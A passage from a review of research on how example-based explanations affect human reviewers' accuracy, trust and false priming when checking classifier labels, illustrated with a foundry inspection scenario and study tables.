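The first condition requires the detector to accept the new image as normal. The second limits the total change across the pixels to a small amount $\epsilon$. There may be several ways to make an anomaly normal, so the program produces more than one version. If pink digits and 1s of any colour are normal, it can turn a green 7 into a pink 7 or a green 1. Together, the two versions show that both the colour and the shape mattered, while a heat map tends to pick out only the shape.

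Each set of images explains one anomaly, unlike the group contrasts that Davidson and colleagues propose. Liznerski and colleagues tested their images with computed measures of normality and realism, and the main paper includes no experiment with people.

They also tried the method on photographs of industrial defects, where the altered images look like repaired versions of the faulty parts. They found these images accurate but uninformative, because it is already clear what the detector reacted to. An inspector might value them more, because a matched normal version helped people so much with the taxi data. But an image of the flagged bracket without the dark mark would still not show whether the mark was harmless.

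Generated images also have no verified labels. When Liznerski and colleagues trained three detectors to treat ships as normal, two seemed to rely mainly on the background. The program could get an image classified as normal by changing the background and leaving an object that still looked much like the original anomaly. In the foundry, the equivalent would be an image labelled "healthy" that still showed the fault, and a reviewer who trusted it would let a cracked casting through.

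## When the examples are shown

The timing of the examples matters because the order of evidence can sway people. A perfect reasoner would reach the same odds of a fault in any order, but a reviewer can use the same three castings either to test an idea or merely to confirm one they already hold, depending on when they see them.

| When the examples appear | What the reviewer already believes | How false priming could arise |
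|---|---|---|
| In training, before the work starts | Nothing about this casting, but perhaps something about the classifier | A lesson that is too broad makes the reviewer trust the wrong flags |
| With the casting, before the label | A first impression of the image | The examples themselves suggest a wrong answer |
| Together with the label | The classifier thinks there is a fault | The examples seem to confirm a wrong label |
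| After the reviewer's first decision | Their own answer | The label and examples overturn a correct decision |

Each of the experiments below tests only one or two of these timings, and their tasks differ, so comparisons between timings are indirect.

### Teaching people when to defer

Examples shown during training can teach a reviewer where the classifier tends to fail. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, worked out which examples would do this best. They assume that people start with a habit, such as trusting the classifier whenever they are unsure. In their model, people remember from each example whether they or the classifier should have decided that case, and apply the lesson to similar cases. They follow their original habit in all other cases.

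The software chooses the examples in four steps:

1. Collect labelled cases that the classifier did not see in its own training, because it would look too accurate on those it did.
2. For each case, work out whether the person or the classifier is less likely to be wrong.
3. For each possible teaching example, and each possible radius around it, calculate how many errors the learner would avoid by applying its lesson to every case within that radius.
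4. Add the example that avoids the most errors, and repeat until the set is full.

The second step gives each case $i$ a value $r_i$, which is 1 if the person should defer and 0 if not:

$$r_i=1\quad\text{if}\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(h_i,y_i)]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(\hat y_i,y_i)]$$

Here $h_i$ is the person's answer, $\hat y_i$ is the classifier's, $y_i$ is the true label, and $\ell$ is the loss from an error. A strict version of the method accepts a radius only if $r_i$ is the same for every case inside it. With that restriction, the step-by-step search achieves at least 63% of the largest possible reduction in errors, the same guarantee MMD-critic has for its prototypes.

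Suppose the foundry's 140 flags fall into three groups, and an inspector working alone would judge 80% of each group correctly.

| Flagged castings | Flags | Correct flags | Inspector alone would get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin-edged brackets | 60 | 6 | 48 |
| Solid housings | 40 | 34 | 32 |
| Other parts | 40 | 5 | 32 |
| Total | 140 | 45 | 112 |

An inspector who accepts every flag makes 45 correct decisions. Learning to judge the thin-edged brackets without the classifier adds 42, so the software would teach that first. Learning to do the same for the other parts adds 27. An inspector who ignores the classifier starts with 112 correct decisions, and the only useful lesson is to accept flags on solid housings, which adds 2. Both inspectors would end with 114 correct decisions, but they need different examples to get there.

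In simulations with 30 teaching examples, however, Mozannar and colleagues found that the software worked almost as well without information about the learner's starting habit. The gap between the learner's accuracy and that of an ideal rule for deferring grew only from 6.4 to 6.9 percentage points. It grew to 13.5 when the software lacked information about where the learner makes mistakes. A foundry would therefore need records of its inspectors' errors as well as the classifier's.

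#### What people learned

The experiment with people used questions about short passages from Wikipedia. A simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Participants in the taught group worked through nine examples. For each one, they:

1. answered the question or let the AI answer;
2. saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and who should have decided;
3. saw two contrasting cases, one on each side of the region's edge, and a list of the region's typical words;
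4. wrote down a rule for when to rely on the AI.

They then answered 15 new questions, and could hand any of them to the AI without first seeing its answer. A second group had no teaching but could see the AI's answers. Each group had 50 people recruited online. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct one.

| | Taught, AI's answers hidden | Not taught, AI's answers visible |
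|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 57.6 |
| Questions people answered themselves | 67.6 | 57.6 |
| Questions they left to the AI | 50.7 | 57.8 |

Teaching helped people recognise when to answer for themselves, but not when to leave a question to the AI, and overall scores were almost the same. That is a respectable result for people who could not see the AI's answers, but it doesn't show what teaching would add for a reviewer who can see the label.

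Half of the taught group wrote accurate rules, for example that the AI was good at a particular topic. They scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the rest. The rules may have helped, but people who write accurate rules may also be more careful readers. In a third group, which saw examples chosen by another method and no contrasting cases, only 14 of the 50 wrote accurate rules.

Because so many people drew the wrong lesson, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) had software write the rules in a follow-up study, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. They first found groups of cases where people relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model described each group, then revised the description after seeing cases it wrongly included or left out. Training with these rules raised accuracy by 5.2% when people looked for traffic lights in noisy images.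 The training had no effect on multiple-choice questions, where showing the recommendations without it made people do worse.

#### A lesson can prime too

A good rule can still cause individual errors. An inspector who learns to accept all flags on solid housings will accept the 6 false ones, about 5 of which they would have caught working alone. Those 5 errors are false priming, even though the rule improves the total by preventing about 7 wrong rejections.

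Dishonest or outdated examples could do far more harm. Mozannar and colleagues warn that an employer could fabricate the AI's answers during training to make workers rely on it in whatever situations the employer chose. An honest foundry could cause a milder form of the problem by updating the classifier without updating the workers' training.

### Examples before the label

If the examples appear before the label, the reviewer can compare the bracket with them without knowing how the classifier labeled it. This works only if the examples come from both classes, because showing three anomalous castings and no healthy ones would reveal the label.

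Examples can also mislead people when there is no label on the screen. In *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) showed 149 people 60 images, mostly of sports. Participants said whether each image was related to baseball, then predicted whether a classifier would classify it that way. After the first 20 images, one group also saw each image's four nearest neighbours and the other did not. The researchers deliberately chose images whose neighbours often belonged to the other class.

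| Final 20 images | Image only | Image and neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the classifier's answer | 12.8 | 14.3 |
| Images that people classified correctly themselves | about 98% | 93.4% |

The neighbours significantly improved people's predictions. But the classifier was right on 14 of the 20 images, so a person who could recognise baseball and assumed that the classifier could too would have scored about 14. People who saw the neighbours scored roughly the same.

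The second row is more relevant to a reviewer. The same group's error rate rose from 1.1% before the neighbours appeared to 6.6% afterwards, on a task that almost anyone can do. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people began to see the images as the classifier did. Some may have mixed up the two questions, since they answered one straight after the other. An ordinary selection of images would probably have misled them less often, because fewer would have had neighbours from the wrong class.

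If the examples aren't filtered by class, all four neighbours of a baseball picture could show other sports. Liu and colleagues avoided this in the neutral screen they tested on insects and X-rays by always showing one example from each class. In the foundry, the same rule would prevent the reviewer from seeing only faulty castings, which could suggest a fault before the reviewer had considered that the casting might be sound.

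#### Similar cases instead of an answer

Ordinary explanations come after a classifier's answer and justify it. In *Never tell me the odds*, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) removed the answer and showed similar cases with known diagnoses in its place. They call their approach "frictional AI", meaning that the system deliberately leaves some of the mental work to the user.

Sixteen orthopaedists looked for fractures in 18 X-rays of the spine. They diagnosed each X-ray before seeing any examples, so the study also tests what happens after a first decision. The software then retrieved three similar cases, two with the doctor's diagnosis and one with the opposite one. The doctor could keep or change the diagnosis.

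| First diagnosis | Final diagnosis | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 222 |
| Right | Wrong | 5 |
| Wrong | Right | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 50 |

Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, but not significantly (p = 0.53). That test treats the first and final diagnoses as separate samples. A test of only the 16 changes is more sensitive, but a split at least as uneven as 11 to 5 would still occur by chance about one time in five. No group took a second look without the examples, so some of the corrections might have happened anyway.

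Ud Din and colleagues describe the improvement as significant and count this study as evidence that explanations can protect doctors from wrong predictions. The original paper does not support calling the improvement significant. The study also could not test such protection, because no wrong labels appeared on the screen.

Doctors saw two cases that supported their diagnosis and one that went against it, which may help explain why so few changed their minds. A doctor who had missed a fracture saw two healthy spines, which supported the mistake, and one fractured spine. Doctors left 50 of their 61 errors uncorrected, yet when their confidence changed, it rose about twice as often as it fell.

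The most similar cases were also sometimes misleading. One X-ray showed a fracture that is hard to see without a more detailed scan, and the most similar cases had no fracture. Another showed a healthy spine, but the most similar case had a fracture. Cabitza and colleagues consider the first kind of error more serious, because a missed fracture can go untreated while a false alarm usually leads to another scan.

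*From Oracular to Judicial* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2025) tested heat maps for both possible diagnoses instead of examples. Again, 16 clinicians examined 18 spinal X-rays and made a diagnosis before seeing the heat maps. Experienced clinicians became significantly more accurate on complex cases (p = 0.045). This gives some support to showing both sides without a recommendation, but it is weak evidence about training examples in particular.

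### Examples together with the label

Most experiments show examples beside the classifier's answer, when the reviewer already has an expectation that the examples can confirm. Chen and colleagues' results suggested that showing whether the classifier was right about each example helps. Lee, Ng and colleagues (2024) included this information in a system for assessing stroke patients' exercises, described in *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI*. They built the system with recordings of 15 stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink. A neural network assessed how far the patient could move and whether they made unnecessary movements, such as leaning to one side.

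Sixteen therapists used two versions of the screen. Both showed the network's answer and the three features that had most influenced it. One also showed the five training cases most similar to the current patient, with the network's performance on each case and how far therapists had agreed about that case. Lee and colleagues call this "onboarding", although therapists saw the examples while assessing the patient rather than in training beforehand. With each version, therapists assessed eight cases alone, then again with the network's help. The network was wrong on half of the cases.

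The paper's discussion says that the examples led to 2.7% more right decisions. Its table of results gives a much smaller difference:

| Final decisions | Features only | Features and examples |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 88.9% | 89.6% |
| Wrong | 11.1% | 10.4% |

The share of right decisions rose by 0.7 percentage points and the share of wrong ones fell by the same amount, which does not match the 2.7% figure. With 16 therapists and eight cases, 0.7 points is about one decision.

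Another measure looks more favourable to examples. On cases that the network got wrong, the therapists' F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from 79 to 68 after they saw its answer with features only. When they also saw examples, it fell from 86 to 79. Wrong answers misled therapists on both screens, but perhaps less when they had examples. Lee and colleagues report no test of the difference between the two falls. The therapists also scored higher on the set with examples before they saw any AI output, which makes the comparison less secure.

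Therapists averaged 45 seconds per assessment with the examples and 60 seconds without them, so extra material on a screen does not necessarily slow people down, although some participants found the interactive parts confusing.

### After a first decision

A reviewer who judges the bracket before seeing the label can compare their own answer with it. Researchers also use this order to measure reliance. It is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they can adopt the system's answer. The hope is that the label will then inform the reviewer's judgement instead of replacing it.

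Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance, and de Jong and colleagues reported a similar benefit in 2025 from giving people only part of an explanation. A trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 did not show the reduction in over-reliance that its investigators had expected.

#### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told all of them that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. In the experiment, its accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

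Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The others classified the sound first, then saw the answer and could change their own. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In that last block, the people who judged first did worse:

| Last ten recordings, AI always wrong | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| Saw the AI's answer first | 64.6% |
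| Judged first | 52.1% |

The effect of the order changed significantly from block to block (p = 0.037), but the paper's main text contains no separate test of the gap in the last block. The 95% confidence interval for that gap, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. Over all 40 recordings, the two groups did about equally well (p = 0.716), so the people who judged first were probably slightly ahead earlier. The trial is better evidence that judging first did not help than that it does harm.

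In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that the system had broken down. So they cannot tell whether the results came from the mismatch or from the AI's errors.

More troubling, the group that judged first was less accurate with the AI than without it in each of the last three blocks, while its unaided accuracy stayed about the same throughout. In the last block, the AI's answer contradicted every correct first judgement, and many people abandoned theirs. Judging first did not prevent this clear case of false priming.

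Confidence may explain why. The physicians who judged first lost confidence in their own judgements before they lost trust in the AI, although only the AI was getting worse. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI. Only 6 of the 48 reported afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable.

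The trial used no examples. A healthy recording with the same sound might have given a doubtful physician a reason to keep their first judgment. But in the bird experiment by Casolin and colleagues, where everyone also judged first, examples did not help people keep their first judgments.

Experts also revise numerical estimates towards an AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists moved about halfway to the AI's estimate on average (a weight of advice of 0.51). They moved towards it whether or not doing so improved their own estimate, and time pressure seemed to strengthen the effect. An inspector with 140 flags to clear before the end of a shift might likewise make a sound first decision and then give it up too easily.

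#### Keeping the first judgement

Another way to keep people from revising good judgements for bad reasons is not to ask them to revise. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. Their answer stands if they agree, and a second person decides if they don't. In every dataset they examined, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, and in almost all cases it was also more accurate than giving them the advice with an explanation. The researchers attribute the advantage to people's difficulty in telling right advice from wrong.

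The arithmetic shows when this would suit the foundry. Suppose that each inspector is right with probability $p$, the classifier is right with probability $a$, and their errors are independent. The procedure then gives the right answer with probability

$$a\,[1-(1-p)^2]+(1-a)\,p^2$$

When the classifier is right, the procedure fails only if both inspectors are wrong. When the classifier is wrong, both inspectors have to be right. If inspectors are right 80% of the time, the results are:

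| | Classifier alone | One inspector alone | Combined procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 castings | 90% | 80% | 93% |
| The 140 flagged castings | 32% | 80% | 74% |

The formula gives a higher value than $p$ only if $a$ is above one half. Over all the castings, $a$ is well above one half, but inspectors would have to examine all 1,000 and take a second look at about 260. Among the flagged castings alone, the classifier is wrong too often to be given an equal vote, and the foundry would do better to trust one inspector who had not seen the label.

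## Why the same examples help some users and mislead others

In the last calculation, every inspector was right 80% of the time. Real inspectors differ in how well they know the parts, how much effort they can spare and which of the classifier's mistakes they have seen. Each difference can change whether a set of examples helps an inspector spot a false flag or makes the flag more convincing.

### How well people know the material

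Ford and Keane asked 96 native English speakers to judge a neural network's labels for 21 ordinary handwritten digits and 21 Kannada numerals, which were unfamiliar to them. The network had mislabelled 9 in each set. Participants first saw the average image of every numeral, and each label came with three nearest neighbours that a twin system had found in the training data.

| | Familiar digits | Kannada numerals |
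|---|---|---|
| Right labels recognised as right | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong labels recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Helpfulness of the examples beside wrong labels (out of 5) | 3.49 | 3.71 |
| Average time spent on a wrong label | 15.4 seconds | 15.4 seconds |

The first two rows exclude people who gave a neutral rating. Of the rest, 57% accepted a wrong label for a Kannada numeral, which is worse than chance. Calculated from these percentages, d′ falls from about 3.4 to 1.1, so people were much worse at telling right labels from wrong ones, not just more lenient.

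They also seem not to have noticed, since they spent no longer on the wrong labels, found the examples about as helpful and reported similar trust in the system. If inspectors did as well as these participants, they would judge 84% of the foundry's flags correctly based on the results for familiar digits, and 58% based on the Kannada results.

Ford and Keane conclude that the examples did not help people catch errors in the unfamiliar numerals. Their design can't establish this because everyone saw examples. It can't show false priming either, although the dog-breed experiment, which included people who weren't shown close neighbours, suggests it.

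### Examples chosen for one person

If knowledge matters this much, a new inspector and an experienced one may need different examples. Rong, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *I-CEE*, describe software that estimates what a user knows and picks training images to fill the gaps. It works in three steps:

1. The software finds a set of "concepts" in the classifier's internal representation, such as a colour or a shape.
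2. The user labels some images. The software then gives each concept a weight between 0 and 1, choosing the weights that best reproduce the user's labels. A weight near 0 means that the user seems to ignore the concept.
3. The software scores each training image and shows the user the ones with the highest scores.

The score for an image $x$ is

$$g_\omega(y\mid x)-g_\omega(y\mid x,e)$$

where $g_\omega$ is the simulated user with weights $\omega$, $y$ is the classifier's label and $e$ is the image's heat map. Suppose a simulated inspector gives the label "anomalous" a probability of 0.6 from the image alone, but only 0.2 once the heat map narrows attention to the region that the classifier used. The score is 0.4, probably because this inspector cannot interpret that region. A casting on which the probability drops from 0.90 to 0.85 scores 0.05 and has little to teach. The idea comes from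 research on learning, which has found that people learn most from correcting mistakes they were confident about.

One hundred people studied 20 images with heat maps, chosen by either I-CEE or Bayesian teaching, and then predicted the classifier's labels for 15 new images. With road signs, I-CEE improved their accuracy by 11.5% (p = 0.007). With birds, it made no significant difference overall. On the six bird photos that the classifier mislabeled, people correctly predicted 46.3% of its labels with I-CEE and 40.3% with Bayesian teaching, a difference of about a third of a photo per person.

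Rong and colleagues had every participant study two of the four classes so that they would all resemble one preset user. They then chose examples for that user, without estimating what each participant knew. The road-sign result suggests that choosing examples for a known gap in knowledge helps. Whether the software can find that gap in a real inspector remains untested.

I-CEE also treats the classifier's label as the right answer, because it is designed to make the classifier predictable. An experienced inspector who correctly reads thin edges as harmless would disagree with many flags, and the software would treat this as a gap in the inspector's knowledge. The inspector would then learn to predict the false flags and might begin to share the classifier's mistake. Running the same search with labels that inspectors had confirmed would be safer for the foundry.

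### Pictures, charts and layout

Even well-chosen examples don't help people who can't interpret them. In *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020) asked 33 staff at an American national laboratory to decide whether to follow a classifier that identified the species of a leaf with 71% accuracy.

The examples came from the predicted species and from others. The software linked each training leaf to its nearest neighbours, traced the shortest paths from the new leaf, and ended each path at the first leaf of a different species. For the foundry's bracket, a path might run through two anomalous castings to a healthy one, so the reviewer could see roughly where one class ends and the other begins.

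The researchers arranged the leaves in three ways: a grid with a column for each species, a tree with the new leaf at the top, and a graph that also showed links among the training leaves. Each leaf appeared as a photograph or a rose chart, a circular diagram of the 14 measurements that the classifier used. Participants tried all six combinations, as well as screens without examples. They judged 27 leaves on each screen and learned after every decision whether it was good.

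Yang, Huang and colleagues report their results as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, where 0.8 usually counts as large. Examples increased the share of good decisions and reduced the share of wrong recommendations that people followed, with values such as 0.84 and −1.01. Replacing charts with photographs had a larger effect on good decisions, at 1.90.

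Layout mattered less. With photographs, people made about equally good decisions in all three layouts, and most preferred the grid. With rose charts, they made better decisions with the tree than with the grid, although they rated the grid easier to understand. The researchers therefore recommend a grid for material that people can read easily and a tree for harder material.

The rose charts were the more faithful explanation because they showed exactly what the classifier had used. The photographs contained details the classifier never received, which let people check the species for themselves.

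A foundry should expect smaller gains than these. On the screens without examples, participants saw only a leaf and a name, and few of them could have recognized a hazel leaf from memory. An inspector already knows what a pore looks like and, unlike the participants, rarely learns within seconds whether a decision was right. The experiment also had no screen with only supporting examples, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the leaves of other species.

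### Marking the parts that match

Two X-rays can look alike as a whole while differing in the one place that matters. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built classifiers that compare images part by part:

1. Find the 50 training images most like the new one as a whole.
2. Divide each image into 49 patches and find the five pairs of patches that best connect it with the new image.
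3. Rank the 50 images again, using only those pairs.
4. Predict the most common class among the top 20.

The screen shows up to five neighbours from the predicted class, with boxes around the matching patches. In the bird test, about 60 people in each group accepted or rejected labels, half of which were wrong. Two versions had boxes, and the table includes the better one. The 96.3% is derived from the group's published overall accuracy.

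| What people saw with the label and confidence score | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 89.9% | 41.2% |
| Ordinary nearest neighbours | 96.3% | 33.2% |
| Neighbours with the matching parts marked | 86.0% | 53.5% |

In one case, the classifiers mistook a phoebe for an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw ordinary neighbours accepted the wrong label, and all three who saw marked neighbours rejected it.

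The boxes do not account for the whole 20-point gap in rejecting wrong labels. The groups also had different classifiers, photos and neighbours, and the neighbours from the part-by-part search were more varied. Another group, which saw neighbours from the same search with the boxes hidden, judged 65.7% of the labels correctly, compared with 69.7% for people who saw the boxes. That four-point difference is significant and is a better estimate of the boxes' effect.

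Marked neighbours seem to have made people warier than ordinary ones did, but not more discerning. Calculated from the table, d′ is 1.17 with marked neighbours and 1.35 with ordinary ones. The researchers suspect that boxes on plain background made some people doubt the label. At the foundry's error rate, people who behaved like these participants would judge 64% of flags correctly with marked neighbours, 53% with ordinary ones and 57% with neither. If 85% of the labels were right, they would judge 87% correctly with ordinary neighbours and 81% with marked ones. They would do equally well with either kind if about two-thirds of the labels were right.

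On photos of everyday objects, the boxes made no significant difference. People who saw only the label and score did best, at 81.6%, but the groups saw different photos, so this comparison is rough. Most people can presumably tell a parachute from an ibex without help. Castings are more like the birds, so boxes might help an inspector more than they helped people with these everyday objects.

### Which of the classifier's cases people have seen

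People form an opinion of a classifier from the cases they have watched it handle, and they bring that opinion to each new case. An auditor with little time may see only a few cases. In *Caution to the Exemplars*, Leemann, Rong and colleagues (2023) showed 320 people a model's explanations for either ambiguous cases, on which human raters had disagreed, or unambiguous ones.

Unambiguous cases raised trust when the explanations were plausible, but lowered it when the explanations were highly implausible, because the implausibility was easier to spot. If the foundry's supplier demonstrated the classifier only on obvious pores, the audience would probably notice an absurd heat map. But they would learn little about how well the classifier performs on faint marks near an edge, and might still trust it on those marks.

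How people are introduced to a classifier can matter less than the cases they see afterward. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, introduced 418 people in Britain to a classifier for skin lesions. Some saw no examples, while others saw two high-confidence predictions, two low-confidence predictions, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly blurring or rotating a photo could change the prediction a great deal. Each person then rated 15 predictions from one of five sets.

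The set people received explained much more of the variation in the results than the introduction did. Only the warning about blurred and rotated photos reliably affected how closely people's trust in individual predictions matched the classifier's performance. This match did not improve over the 15 cases, so brief experience did not correct a poor first impression. Participants rated their trust but never had to accept or reject a diagnosis.

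Chance could mislead the foundry's auditors in a similar way. A random sample of 15 flags would usually contain between three and seven correct ones. Even if two auditors both sampled fairly, one could therefore conclude that the classifier is right 20% of the time and the other that it is right 47% of the time.

The order of the cases matters too. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 364 people saw 14 images labelled by a simulated classifier. Except in a control group, the classifier made one mistake, a false alarm at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. Trust was lowest after a severe false alarm at the end, at 2.72 out of 5, compared with 3.35 after a mild one at the same point.

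Differences between individual conditions were significant only among people who imagined they were screening images for military security, not among those who imagined they were moderating social media. People rated their trust as soon as the images ended, so the effect of a late error may fade.

Early errors can affect experts more than novices. Ford and Keane describe an experiment by Nourani, King and Ragan in which experts who first saw correct classifications trusted the system more than experts who first saw errors. The order made no difference to novices.

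Freel and colleagues warn that a designer could arrange a classifier's outputs to end on a success. A foundry could guard against this by choosing and ordering the demonstration castings itself. None of these experiments on the choice and order of cases showed people labelled training examples, and all of them measured trust instead of decisions. They therefore don't show whether a severe false alarm late in the day would make a reviewer more careful with the next flag or just quicker to reject it.

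### Whether checking is worth the effort

A reviewer can ignore the examples altogether. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is often a choice instead of an unavoidable bias. People weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right, and an explanation helps only if it makes checking cheap enough. For a reviewer who would otherwise accept the label, a simple version of the rule is to check when

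$$q\,s\,V>c$$

where $q$ is the chance that the label is wrong, $s$ is the chance that a check would reveal the error, $V$ is the value of catching it and $c$ is the effort of checking.

Suppose catching an error is worth a minute of the reviewer's time and a check reveals half of all errors. A flag has a 68% chance of being false, so it justifies about 20 seconds of checking. When the classifier passes a casting, the chance of error is about 0.6%, which justifies less than a fifth of a second. Under these assumptions, a sensible reviewer would study the examples beside flags and ignore those beside passed castings.

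Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the way out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its route highlighted, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. In the first study, the highlighted route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares). It made no difference in the small or medium ones, though the researchers had expected it to help in the medium ones too. In later studies, over-reliance was lower when the explanation was easier to follow and when correct answers earned more money.

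Explanations helped most in the hardest mazes, but in the experiment with numerals, people given examples did worst on the numerals they found hard. The difference may be due to how hard the explanations are to check. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but checking whether a highlighted line crosses a wall is still fairly easy. When a script is unfamiliar, comparing the examples is as hard as reading the numeral.

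The mazes were a favourable test because a wrong route always contained a visible mistake. Examples may not reveal a mistake, because when the classifier wrongly flags a healthy bracket, the faulty castings shown with it can look exactly like the bracket. In that case $s$ is close to zero, and making the check easier would not help. Also showing the nearest healthy castings is one way to raise $s$.

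#### Explanations that people barely read

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) planned to compare explanation formats but found that many participants hardly looked at the explanations. They analysed data from 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out. Each person made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final decision. Most also saw an explanation of which facts about the student had mattered to the AI's suggestion, shown as highlights, a bar chart or text.

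In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on this step. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the answer that contradicted both the data and the AI, and 87% of the people shown it missed it. That explanation accompanied the easiest case in the set, and the AI had agreed with everyone's first choice, so people had little reason to read on. In general, people spent about half as long on the second decision when the AI agreed with them.

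This pattern is sensible when the person and the AI are both right, but it gives the examples little chance to help when both are wrong. A reviewer who mistakes a thin edge for a pore and then sees the label "anomalous" may never look at the healthy castings. Showing the nearest healthy casting beside the bracket, instead of in a panel the reviewer has to open, would at least make it easier to look at.

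When the AI disagreed with people's first choices, they switched 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. The second figure is the rate of false priming. The format and the reader both seemed to matter:

| People who saw text explanations | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |

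Text explanations persuaded the inexperienced group almost equally well whether the AI was right or wrong. Spillner and colleagues compared the groups only descriptively, and the explanations described features of the case rather than training examples.

#### More material, more confidence

The amount of explanation can itself persuade people. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), people were about equally confident in a medical classifier's correct answers however much explanation they saw. When the classifier was wrong, their confidence tended to rise with the amount of explanation, and they became more willing to accept the answer.

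*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tests example-based explanations of a biased model in an experiment with 83 people. The fullest explanation added histograms and short profiles of similar candidates from the training data. The paper's conclusion, stated in its title, is a reason for designers to consider that similar cases can mislead users as well as inform them. Since the profiles always appeared with the histograms, the experiment cannot show how much the profiles contributed on their own.

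### The conditions side by side

The table lists the effects a foundry could expect from each condition. It assumes correctly labelled examples and enough close matches, which may not exist for rare anomalies. The entries on false priming are mostly inferences, because of these experiments, only the student drop-out experiment clearly separated people's first judgements from their final ones.

| Condition | Accuracy | Trust | False priming | Strength of the evidence |
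|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer knows the material well | Higher, mainly because people catch more errors | Little change | Probably lower | Fairly firm on accuracy; no group without examples |
| The examples fill a known gap in the reviewer's knowledge | Better at predicting the classifier; effect on real decisions unknown | Unknown | Could rise if the classifier's labels count as correct | Weak; a benefit for road signs, none overall for birds |
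| Readable pictures replace charts of features | Higher | Closer to the classifier's real performance | Probably lower | Moderate; large effects, but 33 people who received constant feedback |
| Boxes mark the matching parts | Higher if many labels are wrong | Not measured; people reject more labels | Probably lower | Moderate for similar-looking birds; no clear effect on everyday objects |
| An audit uses only clear cases | Unknown | Higher if the explanations are plausible, lower if they are absurd | Unknown | Moderate on trust; none on decisions |
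| The latest error is a severe false alarm | Unknown | Lower | Unknown; people may also reject correct flags | Moderate for military screening; no clear effect for social media |
| Checking is easy and reveals errors | Higher on hard tasks | Unknown | Probably lower | Firm for mazes; untested with training examples |
| The reviewer already agrees with a wrong label | Little benefit from examples | Unknown | The label may confirm the mistake | Moderate on reading time; indirect on errors |
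| The screen holds more than people will read | Probably lower when the label is wrong | Higher | Probably higher | Weak; few studies, and little on examples alone |
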